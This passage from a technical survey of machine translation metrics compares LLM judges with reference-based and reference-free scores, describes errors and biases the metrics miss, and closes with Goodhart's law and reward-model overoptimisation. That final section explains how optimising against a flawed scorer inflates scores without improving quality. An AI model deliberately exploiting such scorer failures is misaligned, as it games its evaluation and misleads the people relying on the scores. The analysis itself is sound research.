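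LLM judges improved within a year, but the tables don't show how much of their apparent gain in scoring single segments comes from the models. WMT also replaced tie-calibrated accuracy with PDP, so the two years' segment-level figures are on different scales, and annotators now saw three translations side by side. A judge that spots big differences but gives near-equal translations the same round score does better under PDP.

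*Hy-MT3* also presents Tencent's judge, TransRubric, which prompts a language model to look for specific kinds of error. Running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, it scored 0.744 on segments and 0.920 on systems. Its average is 0.002 higher than the plain Gemini judge's, and Tencent ran the test after WMT had published its results, so the gain is weak evidence that the more elaborate prompt helps.

A second test in the same report shows more about the limits of human scoring. Ten professional annotators scored three translations of each of 217 texts. English translation experts then revised the scores, and the averages of the revised scores served as the correct answers. The typical annotator picked the better translation in only 54.7% of pairs, and the best reached 61.3%. TransRubric, this time running on two other models, reached 59.9%. The annotators had an advantage because the correct answers came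 partly from their own scores. When people disagree this much about close translations, a low segment-level result partly reflects noise in the human scores.

The WMT26 findings carry the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", according to the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. This is encouraging for companies that need to keep confidential text in-house, but not every open model evaluates translations well. The Llama-based entry in Tencent's table ranked systems about as well as chrF and did much worse on segments.

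### How much does the missing reference matter?

CometKiwi's results make reference-free scoring look hopeless, and Gemini's make references look unnecessary. Both comparisons mix the effect of the reference with the effect of the model. The 2025 results include two metrics that ran both ways, which gives a cleaner test:

| Comparison | Gain at system level | Gain at segment level |
|---|---|---|
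| TASER with and without a reference | 0.013 | 0.050 |
| MetricX-25 with and without a reference | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| COMET-22 compared with CometKiwi-22 | 0.183 | 0.055 |

A reference helped TASER and MetricX-25 by at most 0.05. The system-level gap between COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 is about four times that. These two metrics were trained on the same human scores, but they have different encoders and combine the texts differently. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from these differences rather than from the reference, although a weaker model may also depend more on its reference.

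A reference may make little difference to a strong LLM judge. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge in five languages, with and without references. Adding the reference changed its correlation with human scores by less than 0.07 and did not consistently improve it. TASER's gain of 0.05 on segments is still worth having if a reference is already available. The WMT26 table can't show whether a reference helps, because no model in it appears both with and without one.

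### When the reference is poor

All this assumes that the reference is good. In 2023 WMT's organisers found that bad references had weakened the agreement between metrics and people for some language pairs. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined WMT's MQM data, in which annotators had scored the references along with the machine translations. The Chinese–English reference from 2023 ranked 12th out of 16 entries, and 87% of its segments contained at least one error. WMT's organisers showed how to build a better reference by selecting system outputs that annotators had rated highly. This helps diagnose the problem, but anyone who already has such ratings has little need for a metric.

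Kim and colleagues argue that human references are no longer the best translations available. In 2022 and 2023, a reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, no reference ranked first in any of the three pairs. The reference ranked second for Japanese–Chinese and eighth for English–Spanish, and the two English–German references ranked sixth and ninth.

Machines seem to have overtaken the reference translations in only some languages, mainly those with a lot of training data. According to Lavie and colleagues, human judges in 2025 ranked the reference alone at the top in five language pairs, including English–Estonian and English–Icelandic, but much lower for Czech–German, English–Russian and English–Chinese.

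Lavie and colleagues used this split to test how much a poor reference hurts, comparing each metric's system-level agreement on the five pairs with excellent references and the three with mediocre ones. With mediocre references, agreement dropped by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF and 0.151 for BLEU, but only 0.043 for COMET-22. It rose by almost 0.2 for several small reference-free judges. Since these judges don't use the reference, the rise must have another cause, probably the languages. Russian, Chinese and German are easier for these models than Icelandic or Estonian. The drop for chrF and BLEU is therefore stronger evidence that poor references hurt them, because they got worse on the language pairs where other metrics did better.

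Kim and colleagues also deliberately introduced seven kinds of error into the references for 705 segments in each of three language pairs, then checked whether the same translation scored higher with the clean reference or the damaged one. xCOMET and MetricX-24 performed best overall. When the error was a swapped name, such as "Vicente Siso" for "Pablo Picasso", chrF gave the translation a higher score with the damaged reference 98% of the time, and scores rose by 43 points on average.

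A wrong name alone can't explain the rise in score. chrF counts shared characters, so changing a name in the reference should normally lower the score. The rise was also largest, at 49 points, in the segments with the fewest names to swap. GPT-5.5 wrote the altered references and may have reworded the rest of the sentence, bringing it closer to the machine translation. Until someone rules this out, the name-swapping results are weak evidence about how metrics handle names.

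The same paper includes a test with natural mistakes. For English–German in 2024, the researchers treated one human reference as the translation and scored it against the other, keeping only the 288 segments where annotators had found no errors in the translation. The translation's average chrF score was 59.9 when the other reference was also clean and 52.2 when it was flawed. CometKiwi's scores also fell, from 0.963 to 0.895, although it doesn't use a reference. The flawed references were probably in harder passages, where scores would be lower anyway, so the drop in chrF isn't clear evidence of damage from bad references.

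### Post-edited and synthetic references

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team built WMT26's synthetic references, the "pseudo-references" mentioned earlier. Seven language models translated each document, most of them with several different prompts. Three reference-free metrics scored the translations, but the final selection depended mainly on MetricX-24, and GPT-5.5 repaired a few weak choices. The team preferred MetricX because it agreed best with human judges on the 2025 data. Even so, on single segments it picked the better translation in only 58% of pairs, compared with 57% for CometKiwi and 56% for xCOMET.

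The synthetic references worked surprisingly well for ranking systems. Kanojia and colleagues compared them with human translations written from scratch, on 1,363 segments that had both. They ranked 30 systems by chrF with each set of references, then measured agreement with the human judges' ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The agreement was 0.83 with the synthetic references and 0.82 with the human ones. Across all 16 language pairs and 38 systems, it was 0.63.

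Synthetic references introduce their own bias. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of the references and got the highest chrF score of any system, but human judges ranked it eighth. The references also varied in quality. On the 100-point human scale, those selected from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro were within 2 points of the strongest systems, while those from smaller specialised models were 14 to 17 points behind. A good overall ranking therefore doesn't mean that every reference is reliable for scoring a single segment.

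Post-edited references (corrected machine translations) raise a different problem. Kim, Park and Kim, who also wrote *REBEAL*, entered a reference-free judge called FACET in WMT26. It prompts GPT-4.1 mini separately for accuracy, fluency and consistency. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports an average rank of 1.3 for post-edited human translation and 13.3 for human translation from scratch. These averages cover different languages, but Czech–German and Czech–Vietnamese had both kinds of translation, and for each pair FACET ranked the post-edited version first and the one written from scratch fifteenth.

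Perhaps the post-edited translations really were better. A translator who starts from a strong draft can spend the time fixing its mistakes, and human judges had already ranked the Czech–German reference between 9th and 12th out of 21 in 2025. But FACET may also give higher scores to text that follows the source closely, as post-edited machine translation usually does, and lower scores to freer translations written from scratch. Its results for Estonian and Icelandic suggest this. It ranked the human translations ninth and eighth, although human judges had put the references for these languages alone at the top a year earlier. The texts and competing systems were different, so this evidence is weak. The FACET paper was written without human scores and leaves both explanations open.

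### Why the language direction matters

A metric that agrees well with human judges on average may agree poorly in a particular translation direction. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) groups directions by whether each language is high-resource, meaning that plenty of text exists for training. The average correlation with human scores for CometKiwi, which uses no reference, was 0.541 between two high-resource languages but 0.325 between two low-resource ones. The best single metric with a reference fell less, from 0.588 to 0.453. This suggests that a reference helps most with low-resource languages, for which references are hardest to get.

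Some metrics' poor agreement with human judges has little to do with the amount of data. English to Egyptian Arabic was among the directions with the lowest correlations in *Omnilingual MT*. Annotators often marked translations down for using Modern Standard Arabic, and the metrics did not detect this. English to Plains Cree and French to Zarma also had low correlations, partly because there were very few good translations to tell apart.

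A metric's agreement with human judges can change when the direction of translation is reversed. In *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), BLEU's agreement with human judges was close to random for translation from Spanish to Esperanto but moderate from Esperanto to Spanish. MetricX and COMET agreed more closely with the judges in both directions, although the human scores used to train them included no Esperanto. A metric's underlying model can already have been trained on a language that is missing from the scored examples.

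Researchers have also tested nine reference-free metrics much more broadly, on professional translations in 41,412 language directions, and found none that was reliable everywhere. Scores were higher when the metric's documentation listed the target language as supported, even though professionals had translated all the texts. Simply combining the metrics didn't help, because weak ones diluted the strong ones. Someone who works with several languages may need a different metric for each.

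LLM judges look steadier, at least in the few languages that researchers have checked. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, the Gemini 3 Flash judge's scores correlated with native speakers' ratings at above 0.86 for French and Indonesian, and at 0.73 or higher for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. Comparing scores between languages is still unsafe, and not only with COMET. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tested nine metrics on translations of matched quality and found that they scored some languages higher than others.

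### What to choose

When a good reference exists, the best choice is a strong LLM judge that is given both the source and the reference. TASER with a reference had the highest overall average in 2025, and the reference helped most on single segments. chrF and COMET-22 are useful additions because they need little compute, anyone can rerun them, and they make different kinds of mistake from the LLM judge. If their scores favor a different system than the judge's do, someone should read the translations before deciding. A team that can't use an LLM judge would do better with COMET-22 or chrF than with CometKiwi-22.

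To check whether a reference is good, WMT mixes it in with the machine translations and has people score it without knowing which it is. If it ends up in the middle of the ranking, BLEU, chrF and YiSi-1 are unsuitable, because they lower a system's score for translating better than the reference. COMET-22 is less sensitive to the quality of the reference, but a strong judge that works from the source alone is safer. Kim and colleagues suggest reporting a score with the reference next to one without it, ideally from the same family of metrics. A large gap is a reason to check the reference, though a small gap doesn't prove that the reference is right.

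When there is no reference, recent results favour a current LLM judge such as Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the two 2025 language pairs without references, English–Italian and English–Maasai, GEMBA-v2 had the best system-level score, 0.764, while CometKiwi-22 was again close to chance, at 0.517. For confidential text, a company can run MetricX-25 on its own computers in reference-free mode, which did clearly better than CometKiwi in 2025. chrF with a synthetic reference can also rank systems, as long as none of those systems helped to write the reference.

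The published averages become less reliable as a language differs more from the ones in these tests. Before relying on any metric for translation into or out of a language like Maasai or Ligurian, a team should have people score a sample of translations in the same direction, with at least two translations of every source text. With only one translation of each, a metric that merely recognises easy passages would look as good as it did in the example at the start of this section.

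## Errors that reference-free metrics miss

A metric's average agreement with human judges doesn't show which mistakes it can detect. To find out, researchers change a translation in a known way and check whether the score moves as it should. Anyone who can read both languages would notice some of these changes, and a few would be obvious even to someone who can read neither.

### A baseline that sees only the candidate

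WMT's 2024 test shows that an average can prove little. In *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) included a baseline called sentinel-cand-mqm, which predicts MQM scores from the candidate translation alone. It would give "I don't speak Spanish", a flawless English sentence, the same score whatever the Italian sentence had been.

Even so, the candidate-only baseline averaged 0.650 over six tests of agreement with human judges, slightly above CometKiwi's 0.640, and the organisers ranked the two as tied. That year's source-only baseline scored 0.513, which is 0.137 below the candidate-only baseline and 0.127 below CometKiwi.

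A metric can rank many translations correctly just by how well they read, probably because systems that write clumsy German also tend to mistranslate more, and MQM annotators deduct points for clumsy writing anyway. A metric that does this will fail on a fluent translation with the wrong meaning. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found this problem in reference-free metrics.

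A metric could evidently get 0.64 on this test without checking the meaning at all, so we can't tell from the average whether CometKiwi checks it. CometKiwi may still use the source, since two metrics can reach the same average in different ways. The baseline also had an advantage because it was trained on MQM scores, the kind WMT used in the test, while CometKiwi was trained on direct assessments.

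*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) argues that only comparison with the source can establish whether a translation is faithful. A well-written translation can still be unfaithful, and one that agrees with a reference may share the reference's misreading of the source. On this view, a metric that uses both should prioritize the source when the two conflict.

### One wrong detail

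A more direct test changes one detail of the translation and keeps the source the same. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) used 1,850 English–Greek examples, each with a correct translation and an erroneous one. CometKiwi scored the correct version higher in 1,748 of them, or 94.5%. If the erroneous versions read naturally, a metric that didn't use the source would score the correct version higher only about half the time, so CometKiwi probably uses the source to some extent.

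CometKiwi was weaker on certain errors, choosing correctly in 89% of the pairs with a pronoun error, 83% of those with the wrong tense or aspect, and only 72% of those with a wrong date or time. Five general-purpose models, which measure how close two sentences are in meaning, chose correctly in 93% to 100% of the date and time pairs. An encoder can evidently represent the difference between two dates, but CometKiwi's training on human scores may not have taught it that the difference matters, perhaps because translation systems rarely get dates wrong.

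The score gaps were also small, with a median difference of 0.044 between a correct translation and its erroneous version. In live use there is no correct version to compare with, so a drop of that size is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in scores between sentences. A metric that gets 94% of pairs right may still be poor at deciding which translations are safe to publish.

A metric can miss errors even when it has a reference. *VakyArth* (2026) gives an example in which someone waiting at the back gate of a station sends a message in Malayalam telling the other person not to come there. The language model Qwen3-32B translated this part as "Come here" and left out the back gate. COMET, with a reference, gave the translation 0.78, while human raters gave it 1 out of 5. Most of the words match the reference, so COMET's averaging can hide the mistake. Researchers who used COMET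 to choose between candidate translations noticed a similar weakness with numbers and names.

### Missing and added text

Metrics that mark errors in the candidate translation can't easily mark omissions, because there are no words to mark. WMT's 2026 error-marking task therefore has a separate field where a program reports no omission, a minor one or a major one.

*AskQE* (2025) measured how much various changes affect xCOMET and MetricX scores when neither metric has a reference. The table shows average scores for translations from English. Higher is better for xCOMET and lower is better for MetricX.

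| Change to the translation | xCOMET, Spanish | MetricX, Spanish | xCOMET, Hindi | MetricX, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistake | 0.926 | 1.832 | 0.630 | 3.334 |
| Word replaced by a synonym | 0.882 | 3.325 | 0.611 | 3.237 |
| Harmless addition | 0.904 | 2.394 | 0.571 | 3.605 |
| Addition that changes the meaning | 0.885 | 2.519 | 0.534 | 4.141 |
| Critical omission | 0.870 | 3.462 | 0.517 | 4.599 |
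| Critical change of meaning | 0.712 | 6.510 | 0.491 | 5.391 |

xCOMET and MetricX scores both worsen sharply when a Spanish translation states something different from the source. But a critical omission lowers the xCOMET score by only 0.012 more than replacing a word with a synonym does. An addition that changes the meaning scores slightly better than the synonym on xCOMET and clearly better on MetricX. The pattern is much the same in French, where xCOMET averages 0.830 for omissions and 0.845 for synonyms. In Hindi, both metrics rank the critical errors below the minor ones, so a test in one language may not predict the result in another.

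A reference should help detect omissions. chrF rewards coverage of the reference, so cutting a phrase usually lowers the score. However, chrF would also give a lower score to a good translation that was merely more concise. *AskQE* proposes evaluating translations by question answering, which suits omissions because a translation can't answer a question about a detail it leaves out.

### Choices the source doesn't settle

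Some languages require a choice that English leaves open. Tamil has one word for a "we" that includes the listener and another for a "we" that doesn't. Either word fits a source sentence that has only "we", though the rest of the conversation may show that one is wrong. A metric that uses only the source sentence and its translation has no basis for lowering the score. The programme on Machine Translate's WMT26 page lists a paper, *Obligatory Slots*, with a subtitle that makes this point, "Dropping a Distinction the Source Never Made Is Free".

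A reference should help if its translator saw the whole conversation, because the translator also had to choose a word. An LLM judge could use the same information if the prompt included the surrounding text. If the prompt includes only the sentence, the judge has no more information than CometKiwi.

A metric may also favour one choice when nothing in the source supports it. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) tests for this using sources that don't reveal a person's gender, dividing the metric's score for the feminine translation by its score for the masculine one. A ratio consistently above or below 1 means the metric favours one gender.

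### Longer translations

A passage's length alone can change its score. Zhang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, tested this on professional translations from English into German, Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Portuguese. They built five passages from the first five segments of each document, with one segment in the first passage, two in the second, and so on. Each segment was one or two sentences long. They excluded documents of more than 500 tokens, which left 472 documents, with between 37 and 54 per language.

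Professionals had translated the documents in full context and then revised them, so the researchers treated every passage as error-free. An unbiased metric should therefore give the fifth passage the same score as the first. The researchers put all scores on a 100-point scale, where a minor MQM error lowers the score by 4 points and a major one by 20.

| Reference-free metric | Drop from one segment to five, range over ten languages |
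|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 4.0 to 8.0 points |
| CometKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 points |
| AutoMQM, on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 | 1.7 to 5.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 1.8 to 8.5 points |

MetricX's score fell in 80% of the documents, ranging from 69% for Arabic to 91% for Japanese.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the drops are too large to come from real errors. But error-free text is hard to find, and Popov and colleagues' linguists found faults even in a professional reference. A loss of 4 to 8 points equals only one or two minor errors spread over four extra segments. Comparing three sizes of MetricX-24 on the same passages gives better evidence of bias. On the metric's original 25-point scale, the predicted penalty rose by 1.47 for the largest model, 2.61 for the middle one and 4.16 for the smallest. All three models scored the same errors, so real errors can't explain why the smallest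 model's penalty grew almost three times as much as the largest's.

The researchers also inserted one error into the first segment of the English–German and English–Chinese passages. When the error was major, MetricX's score changed less as clean segments were added. A minor error made little difference to the length effect, and AutoMQM showed no consistent pattern.

A second experiment compared long and short translations of the same source. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote five versions of each text, and the researchers kept the shortest and the longest after checking by hand that both were valid. If the two are equally good, the shorter one should win half the time. The table shows how often the shorter one won, averaged over the ten languages. Each direction had about 1,000 pairs that differed in length by at least 2.5%.

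| Reference-free metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.7% | 54.9% |
| CometKiwi | 58.2% | 64.0% |

The results vary widely between languages, which the averages don't show. For Hindi–English, the shorter version won 76% of the time with MetricX but 42% with CometKiwi. For Chinese–English, it won 36% of the time with MetricX and 75% with CometKiwi. Both metrics scored the same pairs, so a simple rule that shorter is better can't explain both sets of scores. The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first because it had only about 100 pairs per language, and because a valid short version may actually be better than a wordy one.

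Versions of MetricX-24 that use a reference also lost points as the passages grew, but fewer. The table of drops shows that LLM judges lost points too. Zhang and colleagues also cite a study in which LLM judges marked fewer errors in longer texts. The two findings are compatible if a judge marks nonexistent errors in clean passages and overlooks real ones in flawed passages.

They trace the bias to training data, in which long translations rarely have a perfect score. A model can learn from this that length itself is a bad sign. Their correction trains MetricX to predict errors per token instead of the total:

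D = R / |h|

Here R is the human penalty and |h| is the length of the candidate in tokens. A penalty of 6 on a 60-token translation becomes 0.1. To score a new translation, the program multiplies the predicted D by the translation's length. This reduced the bias only for passages of more than three segments. If the model predicts even a small D for a clean text, the total penalty still grows with length. The experiment also doesn't show whether the corrected metric agrees better with human judges. For now, anyone comparing systems should at least divide the texts into the same segments for every system.

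### Empty, garbled and wrong-language output

BLEU and chrF give an empty translation zero because it shares nothing with the reference. Learned metrics often don't. Besides the unrelated sentences mentioned earlier, Zouhar and colleagues scored empty lines and the same unrelated sentences with their words scrambled. These are some of the average scores:

| Output | COMET-22, English–German | CometKiwi, English–German | COMET-22, German–English | CometKiwi, German–English |
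|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translations | 0.837 | 0.800 | 0.855 | 0.794 |
| Empty lines | 0.335 | 0.315 | 0.353 | 0.537 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.373 | 0.333 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Unrelated, words scrambled | 0.244 | 0.232 | 0.264 | 0.307 |

For German–English, CometKiwi gives an empty line a score of 0.537, well above its score for a fluent but unrelated sentence. The score for an empty line also varies with the source, although an empty line is an equally useless translation of any source.

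Occasionally, an empty line even scores higher than the real translation. Across 12,861 segments in eight language directions, this happened 21 times with COMET-22 and 25 times with CometKiwi, so the reference made little difference. Some of those translations may have been terrible. Such cases hardly affect an average over thousands of scores, but a program that picks the highest-scoring candidate could output an empty line.

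Output in the wrong language can score much higher than unrelated sentences in the right one. When Zouhar and colleagues scored Ukrainian translations as if they were Russian, the COMET-22 score was 0.797, compared with 0.853 for the real Russian translations. Chinese translations in place of Russian scored 0.536, and unrelated Russian sentences scored 0.463. COMET-22 uses a reference in the right language, but CometKiwi has no reference and therefore no information about which language the user wanted. Training a translation model on such a score can make wrong-language output more common.

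In a small test on 18 Japanese–Chinese segments, *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) compared a translation entirely in English with one that mixed English and Chinese. CometKiwi scored the all-English version higher in 17 cases, and MetricX-25 did so in 16, even though it had a Chinese reference. BLEU, chrF and COMET-22 always scored the mixed version higher, as did mr7.2.1, an LLM judge that prompts Gemma 3 without a reference. A translation with no Chinese is of little use to a Chinese reader, though people may disagree about how bad the mixed text is.

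The LLM judge was less reliable with empty translations. It gave most of them very low scores, but it scored some empty translations of whole sentences or longer passages in the top half of its range. MetricX-25 scored empty translations around the middle of its range, even though Google included artificial bad translations in its training data.

Knowles and colleagues also tested output from translation models at early stages of training, when it was mostly nonsense. CometKiwi and MetricX-25 had trouble ranking the worst of these models. UvA-MT, a metric that scores a translation by the probability a language model assigns to its words, rated the worst one about as highly as real WMT systems. The nonsense was repetitive, and repeated words are easy to predict, which may explain the high score.

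Most of these failures are easy to prevent. Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving a score of zero to empty output and to output that a language-identification program identifies as being in the wrong language. They also suggest checking the results against BLEU or chrF, both of which require a reference.

### Scripts and tokenisers

Before a metric can process a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed list. If the tokeniser drops a character, two words that differ only in that character become identical to the metric. *Translation Metrics Cannot Judge What Their Tokeniser Deletes*, a paper in the WMT26 programme, covers this problem. More often, the tokeniser keeps the characters but breaks an unfamiliar word into many short pieces that carry little meaning.

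Salvin and Hingmire (2026), in *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, looked for this effect in translations from English into five Indian languages, with 1,400 segments for each language. They converted both the candidates and the references to the Latin alphabet, kept the original human scores, and ran COMET-22 again. The COMET-22 score for one flawless Malayalam sentence fell from 0.944 to 0.562.

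| Language | Average score, own script | Average score, Latin script | Agreement with people, own script | Agreement with people, Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarati | 0.857 | 0.706 | 0.590 | 0.341 |
| Tamil | 0.849 | 0.777 | 0.629 | 0.240 |
| Malayalam | 0.841 | 0.701 | 0.651 | 0.460 |
| Marathi | 0.719 | 0.729 | 0.487 | 0.278 |
| Hindi | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.422 | 0.230 |

The rank correlation between COMET's scores and the human ones fell by at least 0.19 in every language, even though COMET had a reference. For BLEU and chrF, the correlation fell by less than 0.07, so they are safer for text that people write in Latin letters. The average score for Marathi barely changed, but only because the worst translations gained points while better ones lost them. One translation that annotators had rated 0 out of 25 rose from 0.366 to 0.627.

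Salvin and Hingmire blame the tokeniser, which split romanised Tamil into 78% more pieces per word. That is plausible, but COMET's training data probably also contained little romanised text, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. The conversion program also makes spelling errors, and nobody rated the romanised versions directly. CometKiwi uses the same tokeniser, so it may well have the same problem, but the researchers didn't test it.

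They offer two corrections. One adjusts the scores so that every language and script has the same distribution. This raised agreement with people from 0.300 to 0.399 across all the texts together. It can't change the ranking of translations within a language, and it would also hide a real difference in quality between languages. The other uses features of the tokenisation to adjust individual scores. It recovered 17% of the lost agreement on average but made agreement worse for Marathi.

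A language can get misleading scores even when it is written in its own script. *IndicDBBench* (2026) translated database questions into several Indian languages and used COMET-QE to choose which translations experts should review. A single cut-off for all languages flagged 26% of the Marathi translations but only 1.5% of the Bengali ones. The flagged Marathi questions worked as well as the others when a language model turned them into database queries, so the paper attributes the high rate to the metric's scale. Script can't be the whole explanation, because Hindi uses the same script as Marathi and only 2.8% of its translations were flagged. A separate cut-off for each language would have sent fewer good Marathi translations to the experts.

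### Test inputs to try first

Scoring a few dozen known good translations alongside damaged versions of them is enough to reveal the worst of these problems. A language model can produce the damaged versions; *XQ-MEval*, for example, prompts the model to delete one important phrase and leave the rest unchanged. WMT also invites researchers to write difficult examples for other teams' metrics, and points to existing collections such as ACES, which covers 68 kinds of problem.

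| Test input | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| An empty translation | Fall to the bottom of the scale, whatever the source |
| A good translation of a different sentence | Fall close to the bottom |
| A good translation into the wrong language, or a copy of the source | Fall close to the bottom |
| A wrong date, number or name, or a missing "not" | Fall much further than it does for a harmless synonym |
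| One important phrase deleted, or one invented | Fall much further than it does for a harmless synonym |
| Several good translations joined into one passage | Stay about the same |
| A shorter and a longer translation of equal quality | Show no regular preference for either |
| The same translation in another script that users write in | Keep good and bad translations in the same order |

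## Why maximising a score inflates it, and what a reference changes

A program that keeps the highest-scoring candidate will tend to select a metric's rare failures, such as the empty lines that outscored real translations. This is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Picking translations by their scores inflates those scores whenever the metric makes errors, even small random ones, and rare failures make the inflation worse.

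### The best of 20 candidates

Suppose a system translates a sentence 20 times and keeps the candidate that a metric scores highest. Let q be a candidate's true quality and e the metric's error, so the metric's score is

m = q + e

If q and e are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), this would be a good metric. Its PDP would be 0.71, close to the 0.736 that *Hy-MT3* lists for Gemini 3.6 Flash and well above COMET-22's 0.610.

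The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87. The scores m have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winner scores 1.87 × 1.41 = 2.64 on average. Quality and error vary equally, so each accounts for half of that, or about 1.32. The winner is better on average than a randomly chosen translation, which would average 0, but the metric shows twice the real improvement.

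A developer might check the gain with a second metric, m₂ = q + e₂. If its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first metric's, they average 0.66 for the winners, half of the first metric's 1.32. The second metric then gives 1.32 + 0.66 = 1.98, which still overstates the true gain of 1.32 by half. Only a metric whose errors were unrelated to the first metric's would give 1.32 on average. Metrics that share an encoder or learned from the same human scores probably share many errors, so a gain on both is weaker evidence than it looks.

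| Candidates | Score on the metric that chose | Score on the second metric | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 1.23 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 2.64 | 1.98 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.44 | 2.29 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The real share of the gain is Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)), where Var is the variance, q is a candidate's true quality and e is the metric's error. This share is one fifth if the standard deviation of quality is half that of the errors, and four fifths if it is twice that of the errors. With 20 candidates, the winner scores 2.09 in both cases, so the score alone can't show whether its true quality is 0.42, as in the first case, or 1.67, as in the second.

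### When more searching makes translations worse

In this calculation extra candidates always help, because huge errors almost never occur. Suppose instead that one candidate in 1,000 has a feature, perhaps a repeated phrase, that adds 10 to its score without affecting its quality. With 20 candidates, at least one has this feature 2% of the time, and the winner's average quality is 1.29. With 1,000 candidates, at least one has it 63% of the time, and such a candidate nearly always wins. The winner's average score rises from 2.8 to 8.3, while its average quality falls to 0.97.

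*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves a version of this. When errors are normally distributed, maximising the score does little harm, but when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, the very highest scores go with lower quality. A common safeguard is to penalise a model in training for moving away from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that when extreme errors are this common, a model can reach very high scores with almost no real improvement, even with the penalty.

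Gao and colleagues measured the effect with reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. Human ratings of thousands of optimised answers would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from most of the labels, and the researchers then maximised the smaller models' scores. The large model's score rose at first and later fell. For the best of n answers it followed

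R = d × (α − β × d), with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β measures the harm from moving further. R peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more searching before R began to fall.

With 20 answers, d is 1.43, and with 60,000, the most tried, it is only 3.16. Sampling stays fairly close to the original model because every candidate has to be something that model would write at least occasionally. Training starts each step from the model the previous step produced, so the distance keeps growing. A text that the original model would almost never write can become the trained model's normal output.

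Nobody has scored text like that, so the metric has no training data for it and its errors may be much larger. The errors are also no longer random, because training reinforces whatever raised the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this effect "extremal Goodhart" and notes that it is harder to anticipate than the "regressional" kind in the calculation with 20 candidates.

Training can do better than sampling. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, it reached a higher peak on the large model's score. The danger is that a developer who watches only the maximised score won't notice when training has gone past that peak.

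How far a metric can safely be optimised depends partly on how much human data it learned from. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is Gao and colleagues' d². Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M, the limit set by the data, by only about 40%. The paper likens the process to picking from a series of normal draws with noisy feedback, which is close to the calculation above.

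### Metrics and reward models

These experiments used answers to general instructions, not translations. Their results probably apply to translation too, because a reward model and a translation metric do nearly the same job. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out that both take a text and return a score meant to match human judgement, though reward models usually cover many tasks while metrics specialise. Fewer than 10% of the citations Gehrmann counted crossed between the two fields.

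Gehrmann also ran the 2022 CometKiwi on the hard translation questions in a benchmark for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher.

| Direction | CometKiwi | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| English–German | 68% | 61% | 69% |
| German–English | 59% | 71% | 62% |
| Chinese–English | 59% | 77% | 76% |

A small, three-year-old metric was competitive on translations out of English, though not into English, so developers of reward models could learn from metrics. But the benchmark used existing translations, and a model that picks the better of two such translations may still misjudge the output of a system trained to score highly. Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods without merging, and cites Goodhart's law as a reason.

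### The case against scoring without a reference

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that the problem is built into reference-free metrics. A translation model scores any pair of source and translation, and a search procedure looks for the translation with the highest score. A reference-free metric also scores such pairs, so adding a search procedure turns it into a translation system. Using the metric to evaluate other systems therefore amounts to judging one model by another.

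They conclude that anyone can maximise the metric directly, that it favours systems that resemble its own model, and that it may penalise translations better than that model's.

Directly maximising a metric can inflate its scores. Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, so that model's normal search produces a translation with nearly the best possible score. The output beat all the WMT 2019 systems on Prism-src but was only average on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares the candidate with a reference. One German source contains "Kater", which means both "hangover" and "tomcat". Prism-src gave the correct reference −1.6 but gave a higher score, −0.4, to a translation saying that the man "has only one powerful cat".

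COMET-QE has no search procedure of its own, so the researchers used it to rerank the output of an existing system. For German–English, this raised the best score from 0.347 to 0.478. Nobody rated the new translations by hand, so the evidence that their quality lagged behind their scores comes from other metrics.

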